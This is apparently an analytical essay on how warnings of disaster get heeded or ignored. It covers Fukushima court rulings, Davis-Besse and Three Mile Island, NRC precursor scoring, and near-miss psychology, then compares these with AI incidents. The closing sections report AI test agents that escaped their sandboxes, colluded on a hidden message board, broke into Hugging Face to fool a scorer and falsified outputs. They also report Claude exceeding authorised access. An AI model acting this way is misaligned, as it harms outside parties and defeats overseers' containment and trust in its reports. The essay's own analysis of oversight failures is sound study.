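The Tokyo High Court overturned the shareholders' award on 6 June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino said TEPCO should have respected the 2002 evaluation, but that the evaluation was not a sufficient basis for making the company begin construction quickly. He too called the tsunami "not foreseeable". Hiroyuki Kawai, the shareholders' lawyer, found this contradictory and said the shareholders would appeal to the Supreme Court. That court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December 2026.

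Kino's position is not strictly contradictory, because a company can take a warning seriously without starting to build at once. But the company should take smaller measures in the meantime, and TEPCO left its main defences unchanged.

CNIC argues that both 2025 rulings followed from the Supreme Court's June 2022 decision. That cannot fully explain the criminal case, because the first acquittal came almost three years before that decision. The 2022 decision also rested on whether a seawall would have worked, while the executives won mainly because the courts thought the evidence available to the executives was too weak.

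### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Courts hearing residents' claims have followed the 2022 decision more directly. In a case covered by the Macau Daily Times, Judge Hiro Misumi repeated that ordering TEPCO to strengthen a seawall would not have prevented the flooding. On 30 July 2025, a court ordered TEPCO to pay one plaintiff about ¥100 million and dismissed the claim against the state. Another group of evacuees settled with the company in August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

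Courts in Osaka, Sendai and Tokyo ruled in the autumn of 2026. Xinhua reported the Osaka ruling, the Japanese Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata reported the Sendai ruling, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported the Tokyo ruling.

| Court and date | Plaintiffs | Claims against TEPCO | Claims against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka District Court, 2 September | 221 people from 79 households, seeking ¥2.9 billion in total | About ¥90 million for some of them | Dismissed, because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident |
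| Sendai High Court, 16 October | Residents of Tsushima, a district of Namie that is still 98 per cent off limits | Dismissed a quarter of the damages claims and refused to order restoration of the land | Dismissed |
| Tokyo District Court, 28 October | 233 people, some of whom had stayed in Fukushima | Just over ¥63 million for 212 of them | Dismissed |

The Osaka and Sendai plaintiffs said they would appeal. Akiko Morimatsu, an Osaka plaintiff who left Fukushima with her children, complained that courts had simply followed the Supreme Court since 2022. If she is right, the number of rulings in the state's favour adds little evidence about what better regulation could have achieved, because the judges were applying the Supreme Court's conclusion.

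### Predicting the tsunami, closing the plant and fitting doors

The verdicts tend to run together three questions that need different amounts of evidence.

Nobody could have forecast the date or full size of the tsunami of 11 March 2011. In January 2011, government seismologists gave a 99 per cent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. The earthquake that came was magnitude 9.0 and broke several sections of fault together, over an area about 450 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide. Local conditions also made the tsunami worse at Fukushima Daiichi. The largest wave was about 6 metres high more than 10 kilometres offshore, and grew to 13 metres partly because earlier waves reflected from the coast reinforced it. At TEPCO's Fukushima Daini plant, 12 kilometres to the south, the tsunami was about 9 metres high.

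However, a tsunami did not have to be that large to disable Fukushima Daiichi. It was much easier to foresee that water might one day rise above the plant's 10-metre ground level than to foresee the 2011 tsunami, and several courts thought TEPCO or the state could have foreseen such flooding. When a judge calls "the tsunami" unforeseeable, it matters whether the judge means the 2011 tsunami or any tsunami high enough to flood the site.

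The second question is whether the evidence justified closing the plant. One simple way to compare responses is by expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. In 2010, TEPCO estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami above the 10-metre ground at slightly less than 1 in 10,000. If such a flood cost the company ¥13.3 trillion, the sum in the shareholders' award, the expected loss would be about ¥1.3 billion a year.

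Closing the plant would have cost far more than that. The six reactors could supply about 4.7 million kilowatts. If they ran 70 per cent of the time, and replacing their output cost an extra ¥5 per kilowatt-hour, closing the plant for a year would have cost about ¥144 billion. The table compares this with two other responses, taking ¥50 billion as the cost of TEPCO's proposed offshore barrier.

| Response | Cost | Time for the expected loss to add up to that cost |
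|---|---|---|
| Doors and flood barriers like those at Tokai-2 | ¥33 million | 9 days |
| Offshore barrier | ¥50 billion | About 38 years |
| Closing the plant for a year | ¥144 billion | About 108 years |

These figures are rough. They leave out any suffering that compensation does not cover, and nobody knew in 2008 what the disaster would cost. Even so, the chance of a flood would have to be about a hundred times higher for a year's closure to save as much money as it cost. On this measure, the criminal courts had good reason to doubt that the executives should have shut the plant. A regulator enforcing a fixed safety goal might have been stricter, because the 2010 estimate implied a risk of containment failure nearly ten times the rough goal.

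The third question is whether TEPCO should have taken cheap precautions, and the same uncertain forecast leads to a different answer. Fukushima Daiichi was a bigger site than Tokai-2, and its watertight doors would have had to hold back deeper water. But even if they had cost a hundred times as much as Tokai-2's, the expected loss they prevented would have matched their cost in two and a half years, or in about ten years if they had only a one in four chance of preventing the disaster. The case for putting generators on higher ground is similar but depends less on how deep the water would be.

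None of this proves that cheap precautions would have saved the plant, but a company can be wrong to skip a precaution even if it might have failed. The courts had little occasion to consider whether the company was wrong in this sense. To hold the state liable, they had to find that a government order would have prevented the accident. To convict the executives, they had to find that the men had a duty to do whatever would have prevented it.

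### How far hindsight weakens the inquiries

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how likely that ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, he gave students in Israel a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how the war ended, and each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated from the facts in the account how likely each outcome had been.

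| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate from those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of the four endings seemed more likely to the students who believed it. At most one could be true, so the students were not just drawing a sensible lesson from history. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood.

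Hindsight bias also affects judgments about precautions. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this with an imaginary flood in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Of the people who considered the danger beforehand, 24 per cent thought a city should pay for a precaution. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent to go without it. Hindsight could therefore have distorted the inquiries' judgment even if they were criticising TEPCO's preparations and not its forecasts.

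Hindsight considerably weakens some of Acton and Hibbs's findings. They cite a list of 12 tsunamis around Japan since 1498 that rose above 10 metres, six of them above 20 metres. The list covers the whole country and more than 500 years, so it is weak evidence of the danger to any one stretch of coast, even if it looks like an obvious warning after 2011. Acton and Hibbs acknowledge the problem, writing that better practice "might" have led TEPCO to foresee the scale of the disaster. They consider the clearest warnings to have been procedural, such as a method for assessing tsunamis that lagged behind international guidance. Anyone could have compared the method with that guidance before the disaster, so this finding is less open to the charge of hindsight.

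Hindsight also cannot explain why the owner of Tokai-2 and the expert both thought, before March 2011, that the evidence called for action. The owner had work done at the plant, and the expert advised TEPCO in December 2008 not to ignore the 2002 evaluation unless the company had positive evidence for doing so.

Investigators searched TEPCO's files because its plant had flooded, and other companies may hold equally alarming calculations about disasters that never came. The Fukushima records therefore do not show how often a calculation like the one in 2008 turns out to be right. This uncertainty matters more when deciding whether to close a plant than when deciding whether to buy a ¥33 million set of doors, which can be worth buying even if most such warnings are false.

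Knowledge of the outcome can also make a decision look better than it was. The Supreme Court had to judge the missing seawall against the actual tsunami, because it was asking whether a wall would have prevented the accident. If the 2011 tsunami had matched the 2008 estimate, the wall might well have kept the water out and the state might have lost the case, even though the minister would have had the same information and made the same choice.

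## 1979 to today: how precursors are counted and why near misses are discounted

Estimating how often warnings prove false requires a record of the warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept such a record since the early 1980s. It began doing so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which closely repeated an event at another plant 18 months earlier.

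### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a false signal cut the flow of water to a steam generator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor could no longer shed its heat properly, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open.

The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Operators also used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor held. With the valve stuck open, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the circuit boiled. The steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The crew interfered with the emergency injection of water, apparently because the tank seemed to be filling. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been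 at only 9 per cent power, and the event did no serious harm.

At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The crew cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak went on for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open, if the crew had not reduced the injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

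Several people had seen the danger in between. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, fuel damage was possible and "perhaps probable". An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs its own reactors, analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to both the manufacturer and the NRC. Nobody passed any of this on to the companies running the plants, so, as with the RBMK's control rods, operators knew nothing of a fault that specialists had described on paper. But the American remedy needed no new hardware, and a clear instruction not to cut the injection while pressure was falling would probably have been enough.

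### Reporting systems after 1979 and 1986

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis urged the NRC to analyse precursors as they appeared. After Three Mile Island, a second inquiry called for both the industry and the regulator to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC responded with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. In 1998 the commissioners moved the programme to the NRC's research office and asked that it stay independent of licensing, so that the people who had approved a plant would not also judge events there.

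Nuclear plant operators share reports through their own organizations. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after Chernobyl. Governments exchange reports through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started in the early 1980s and the IAEA extended to its own members in 1983. Most of these reports are confidential, which makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes but means outsiders can seldom check whether anyone acted on a report.

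Channels like these would have helped most in a case like Davis-Besse, where the knowledge existed but did not reach the control room. They could do less for a company like TEPCO, which heard about the flood at Blayais and examined it but did not change its own plant.

### How analysts score an event

To score an event, analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed as broken, leave everything else at its usual reliability and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged.

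Suppose a plant loses grid power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, a steam-driven cooling pump has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power in time. The core is damaged only if all three happen, so the score is 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. With both generators available, the score would have been 1 in 500,000, assuming they fail independently.

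If the grid never failed, the analysts calculate instead how much the broken generator raised the risk while it was out of service. Suppose that was three months, and that the grid fails once in 20 years. The chance of losing it in those three months is 1 in 80, so the increase is

1/80 × (1/10,000 − 1/500,000) ≈ 1.2 in a million

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time, such as a second generator that was down for maintenance during the same three months. They usually search back no more than a year. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out the classes:

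| Score of at least | Class of precursor | Colour for an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | Red |

The threshold is often higher for events in which the reactor shut down or lost power. For these, the NRC uses the plant's own score for losing both the normal water supply to the steam generators and the condenser that removes their steam. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, that score is 18 in a million, so a transformer fire there in March 2024 that scored 6 in a million did not count as a precursor.

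Adding up the scores gives a rough accident rate. If *n* events with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ occur while a group of reactors runs for a total of *T* years, the estimated rate of core damage is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*

Ten events scored at 1 in 10,000 and one at 1 in 100 add up to 0.011. Over 1,000 reactor-years, that gives an estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The one large event accounts for ten elevenths of the total. If analysts had scored it at 1 in 1,000, the estimate would fall to 0.2 in 100,000, so its accuracy depends heavily on scoring the few worst events correctly.

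*Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, the first study of this kind, was written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and published in 1982. It identified 52 significant events from 1969 to 1979. According to the NRC, it estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, including contributions from Three Mile Island, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California and a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The NRC later described the report as controversial because the estimate was so high. INPO published its own review within about two months.

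The scores are reasonably consistent with what happened afterwards. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists all 57 significant precursors since 1969, excluding Three Mile Island because its core was damaged. Their scores add up to about 1.06. If the scores were right and the events independent, there was about a 29 per cent chance that none of the 57 would lead to core damage, and none did. The absence of core damage is therefore no evidence that the scores were too high, though numbers this small could hardly have provided strong evidence either way.

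### What the model leaves out

A precursor's score depends on which failures the model includes. Suppose Soviet analysts had applied this procedure to the 1983 finding at Ignalina, using a model built on the untested assumption that a scram always shuts the reactor down. The finding would have scored zero whatever the measurements showed, because the chance of core damage is calculated by multiplying several probabilities, and one of them would have been zero. If they had instead assumed that a reactor might be scrammed in the dangerous state once in 100 years, and that one such scram in ten would destroy the core, a year of running with such rods would have scored 1 in 1,000, making the finding a significant precursor.

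The NRC tells its analysts to compare each event with the model and change the model where the two don't match. This works better for events that plainly contradict the model than for hazards the model barely covers. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and high winds in 2020. Most of the models still leave out internal fires and floods, so analysts judge those more roughly. The programme also covers only American events, so it would not have scored Blayais or Madras.

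Scores can also rank the most instructive event low. Analysts later found 36 significant precursors from the years before Three Mile Island. The stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 scored 1 in 1,000, the minimum to count as significant, and 29 of the others scored higher. One of those 29 was at Three Mile Island Unit 2, where a different set of valves stuck open in April 1978. A manager who had this list in 1978 and started from the top would have reached the Davis-Besse event late, if at all.

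The low score was justified because the reactor was barely running and the crew closed the leak in time, so the core was in little danger that day. But the score measured how close Davis-Besse came to damage, and operators of the other plants needed to know how their own crews would respond at full power. The engineer addressed that in the memo. Grouping events by mechanism would also have helped, since relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident.

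### How many warnings there are to act on

Most precursors lead to nothing, and a company that shut its plants after every one would soon go out of business. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US companies filed 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and analysis found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth, a failed generator at Waterford for which the company had filed no report.

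From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors. With about 95 reactors in operation, each reactor had one about every 13 years. Only two of the 74 reached 1 in 10,000. Both were losses of grid power, and together they carried about 65 per cent of the total risk. Earlier counts were far higher. Forester, in *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, describes 109 precursors at 51 reactors in 1982 and 1983, and *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents, 1985, a status report* describes 63 in 1985 alone. The methods have changed too much for an exact comparison, but the NRC thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, which would make the real improvement larger.

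The NRC takes the flat trend of the past decade as a sign that companies are managing risk effectively. That reading is generous, because two events outweigh the other 72, and a count of mostly small events is a poor guide to the chance of a large one. A more specific warning in the same report is that sixteen precursors in three years involved failed emergency generators, equalling the worst such period on record.

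With about seven precursors a year, a regulator can study every one. The score also gives a starting point for deciding how much to spend on a remedy. The Kemeny Commission put the cost of Three Mile Island at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, which it never did. Multiplying that cost by Davis-Besse's score of 1 in 1,000 justifies spending between $1 million and $1.9 million to prevent a single repeat of the event. Writing to every owner of the same reactor would have cost a tiny fraction of this. For an event scored at 1 in a million, the same calculation gives less than $2,000, which would not pay for the investigation. Studying the smallest precursors makes sense mainly because some will turn out to be worse than they looked, or will keep happening.

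The number of false alarms per accident falls quickly as scores rise. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco scored 4 in 10 and 3 in 10, while the other 55 significant precursors scored a total of 0.36. An organisation that fixed the cause of every event like those 55 would therefore act about 150 times for each accident it prevented. As at Fukushima, acting that often makes sense for cheap remedies, such as changing a procedure or replacing a valve, but not for closing a plant for a year.

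On the same scale, one year's exposure to the flood in TEPCO's 2010 estimate fell just short of an important precursor, if such a flood was almost certain to damage the cores. Only two American events reached that class in ten years, so a nuclear company would rarely see even a rough estimate near that level.

### Why a lucky escape reassures people

Even a short list of warnings does little good if people read each warning as good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer.

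In one experiment, people judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft because time was short. Each read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, and the craft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission.

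In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants controlling a simulated Mars rover to decide whether to drive on. A severe storm was almost certain, and such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that about 75 per cent of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Both groups accepted the 40 per cent figure, but the near misses had made people more comfortable with the risk.

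Taking comfort from survival is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a danger, and thinks every chance of failure from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, should put the chance of failure on the first attempt at one in two. After three safe attempts, they should put the chance of failure on the next at one in five. Soviet engineers reasoned this way about past scrams, but that record hardly covered the state of the core that mattered. Participants in the rover experiment already knew the odds, so they had nothing to infer from past survival.

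A game with an imaginary rover is also very different from work in a control room, but Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports a similar pattern in studies of hurricanes and floods. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, so expertise apparently offers little protection against the effect.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less risky ones when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, from an American association of workplace-health specialists, explains their distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident,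 and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. The same event can often be described either way. Madras, for example, could be described as a plant that survived a tsunami or as one that was lucky to keep its grid power. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer made Davis-Besse look vulnerable by asking what would have happened at full power, and a precursor score similarly shows vulnerability as a number.

### Turner, Vaughan and their critics

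The experiments concern individuals deciding within minutes, whereas the warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima went unheeded for years. The British sociologist Barry Turner tried to explain such long delays in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after reading 84 official reports on British accidents. He described an "incubation period" in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate unnoticed, or without anyone grasping what they mean together. People dismiss complaints from outsiders, and they concentrate on a hazard they know well and miss another, much as Japanese regulators and companies focused on earthquake shaking and put off the question of tsunamis.

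The main weakness of Turner's theory is that its material came from inquiries into disasters. Organisations that never have a disaster may also ignore outsiders and misread scattered signs, in which case the signs of incubation would predict very little. Turner knew that inquiries make confused situations look orderly, but had no comparison group. The NRC's records come closer to providing one, though they cover equipment much better than beliefs. Nick Pidgeon and Mike O'Leary, who built on Turner's theory, argued in 2000 that internal politics and the fear of blame, as well as missing information, stop organisations from learning. TEPCO's worry about lawsuits fits their version better than Turner's.

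Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied a single case in much more depth. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the space shuttle that broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The seals were not designed to sustain any damage. Engineers first found damage in 1981, analysed it, and concluded that the margin was large enough to fly. When more appeared on later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, because each decision followed the rules and built on the previous one.

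Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his own theory of accidents, objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it, and their managers overruled them. One of them, the engineer Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could lead to deaths. If Perrow is right, training people to notice slipping standards will achieve little unless those who notice can stop the work.

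Both accounts fit parts of the nuclear record. The Chernobyl crew ran the reactor for hours with its operating reactivity margin (ORM) below the limit. Staff had come to regard that limit as a matter of even heating, which looks like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Her account does not fit TEPCO's civil engineers, who brought their managers a new and alarming figure in 2008. The managers sent it away for study.

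The shuttle managers also made the error of considering only the flights with seal damage. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, the discussion of whether cold weather harmed the seals focused on the seven earlier flights with damage. These had taken place in both warm and cool conditions and showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission on the accident later added the 17 flights without damage. All four launches with seals at 17 °C or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 19 °C or warmer.

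## 2022 to 2026: AI warning shots and what the nuclear cases imply for them

The shuttle commission found the pattern in the seal data only after the crew had died. People who study AI are debating, before any AI catastrophe, whether warnings would help prevent one. Some expect AI systems to cause limited, visible incidents first, and expect companies and governments to correct course in response. Others doubt that such warning shots would change much. The debate was mostly about hypothetical cases until 2026, when AI agents (models that use computers by themselves over many steps) broke into the systems of outside organisations.

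### Whether a warning shot would change anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-developed case for gradual correction. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish the invention of a method, its development into products and its diffusion through society, and stress the big gap between models and products. In the 2025 essay behind the slides, he and Kapoor argue that organisations change slowly, which leaves time to learn. They argue that a company will not trust an AI system with an important decision until it has worked reliably on less important ones, so people would discover early if it was prone to bad failures. In their view, people can learn from many small failures without needing one dramatic warning shot.

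France's response to the Blayais flood and Japan's to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa earthquake give this some support. In both cases, real damage had occurred in the country that had to pay for the repairs.

But the argument assumes that failures happen in ordinary use, where customers and regulators can see them and respond by slowing adoption. The worst AI incident of July 2026 happened during tests inside OpenAI and came mainly from a model the company never meant to release. Slow adoption doesn't protect against failures in models that nobody outside the company uses.

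oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a broader objection. The critic accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Even so, *AI is Not Normal Technology* is not an argument for slowing down. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for a different reason, which is that the West must not let its defences fall behind its adversaries' attacks.

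Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the pessimistic case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic and to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. This research should be easy to stop, because few people profit from it and governments pay for much of it. If a pandemic that killed millions did not lead the world to ban it, Soares saw little hope for AI, where enormous sums are at stake and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

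The pandemic is an imperfect test because scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory. A government that thought the virus came from an animal market had no particular reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about research. The United States did suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in May 2025, but that response took five years and covered only one country.

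Soares allowed for some reaction but doubted that it would be large and precise enough to help. TEPCO also reacted in 2002, when it raised its pump motors slightly, so counting responses is not enough to test either side of the AI debate. The four questions about the reactors' warnings apply here too, especially whether a change addressed the cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well its new models can hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software with a known weakness. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to measure the model's full ability, and runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. In July 2026, agents in these sandboxes found ways to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

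OpenAI let two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

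Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. However, they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade.

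The incident had some of the elements of a much worse one. Separate agents cooperated against the intentions of the people running them, escaped containment and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Other elements were missing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified outputs, but all those the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they had a plan beyond it.

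The table follows OpenAI's account of what its staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving requests for one another on a shared software service | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | At about this time an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
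| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | A security alert led responders to the agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
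| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July led staff to connect their agents with the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day |

By 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the responders knew specifically how containment was failing: agents in a hacking test were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not see its significance, when they dealt with the crash in early July. The warning had stopped partway up the company, much as the notice about the RBMK's control rods seems to have gone no further than plant managers.

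OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight may make the June alert look clearer than it was, since the company's report doesn't say how many similar alerts came to nothing. But stopping a test is cheap. If a day's pause costs a company $100,000 and a break-in costs it $50 million, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but the decision in June was about a relatively cheap precaution, more like fitting watertight doors at a nuclear plant than closing the plant.

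The July repair failed because it was too narrow. OpenAI's engineers blocked the route the agents had used, and on 6 July a few attempts to reach the internet failed. Agents found another route less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Similarly, Soviet engineers cut the graphite off a dozen automatic rods after 1983 and left it on the rest.

### Whether OpenAI's changes meet the cause

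OpenAI's response after 19 July was much broader. The company blocked ExploitGym, removed the shared service from that part of its research systems and, on 25 July, stopped all work with the model that had driven the attack. It then began to address common-cause failure directly by rebuilding its research network with two independent layers of isolation around high-risk tests, so that one broken barrier would not let an agent out.

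Automated monitors now read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions during training and testing. The most interesting change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. In June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. TEPCO kept using its old tsunami height estimate while experts studied the new one. A rule of this kind would have reversed the burden of proof in both cases.

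OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents described their cheating openly. But it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next case, because the company also used its knowledge of this incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. Japan's 2002 tsunami method had a similar limitation because it was based on known earthquakes.

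Isolation and monitoring also don't reduce the agents' tendency to cheat. OpenAI traced this tendency partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for solutions they reached by probing or exploiting their surroundings. In one training run, this probing became more common over time. The company plans to discourage such behaviour in training, set thresholds for intervening and test models at every stage. These measures address the right cause, but OpenAI's August report contained no results showing that they had worked.

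It did report one experiment in which agents' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But the July agents were running without those protections. On 19 July, agents from another internal model used access material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control.

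In the RBMK, a faster scram could offset the effect of steam only after engineers had also reduced that effect. Similarly, stronger sandboxes may not be enough on their own if each new model is better at escaping and just as likely to try.

The outside investigation could not determine whether OpenAI's repair was sufficient. Three people worked at the company for a total of six days, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and the planned remedies from the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its judgment in drafting and editing had been affected because it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

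METR received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, whereas the IAEA's advisers had to judge Chernobyl in 1986 from a Soviet presentation. METR used the transcripts to correct the natural assumption that the agents were mainly trying to steal answers. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read it, and they described those agents as often unreliable. In Fortune's coverage that day, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

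### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access.

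Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August while preparing material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

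Anthropic's first search was narrow, like TEPCO's check after the flood at Blayais. It covered only hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Unlike TEPCO, Anthropic found a mistake of its own and then looked further.

The wider effort led to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and evading limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and judged their practical impact minimal.

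They added evidence that the problem extended beyond hacking tests. An agent that was told to hack and breaks into a computer may have misunderstood the limits of the exercise. That explanation is less plausible for an agent that bypasses a barrier during other work.

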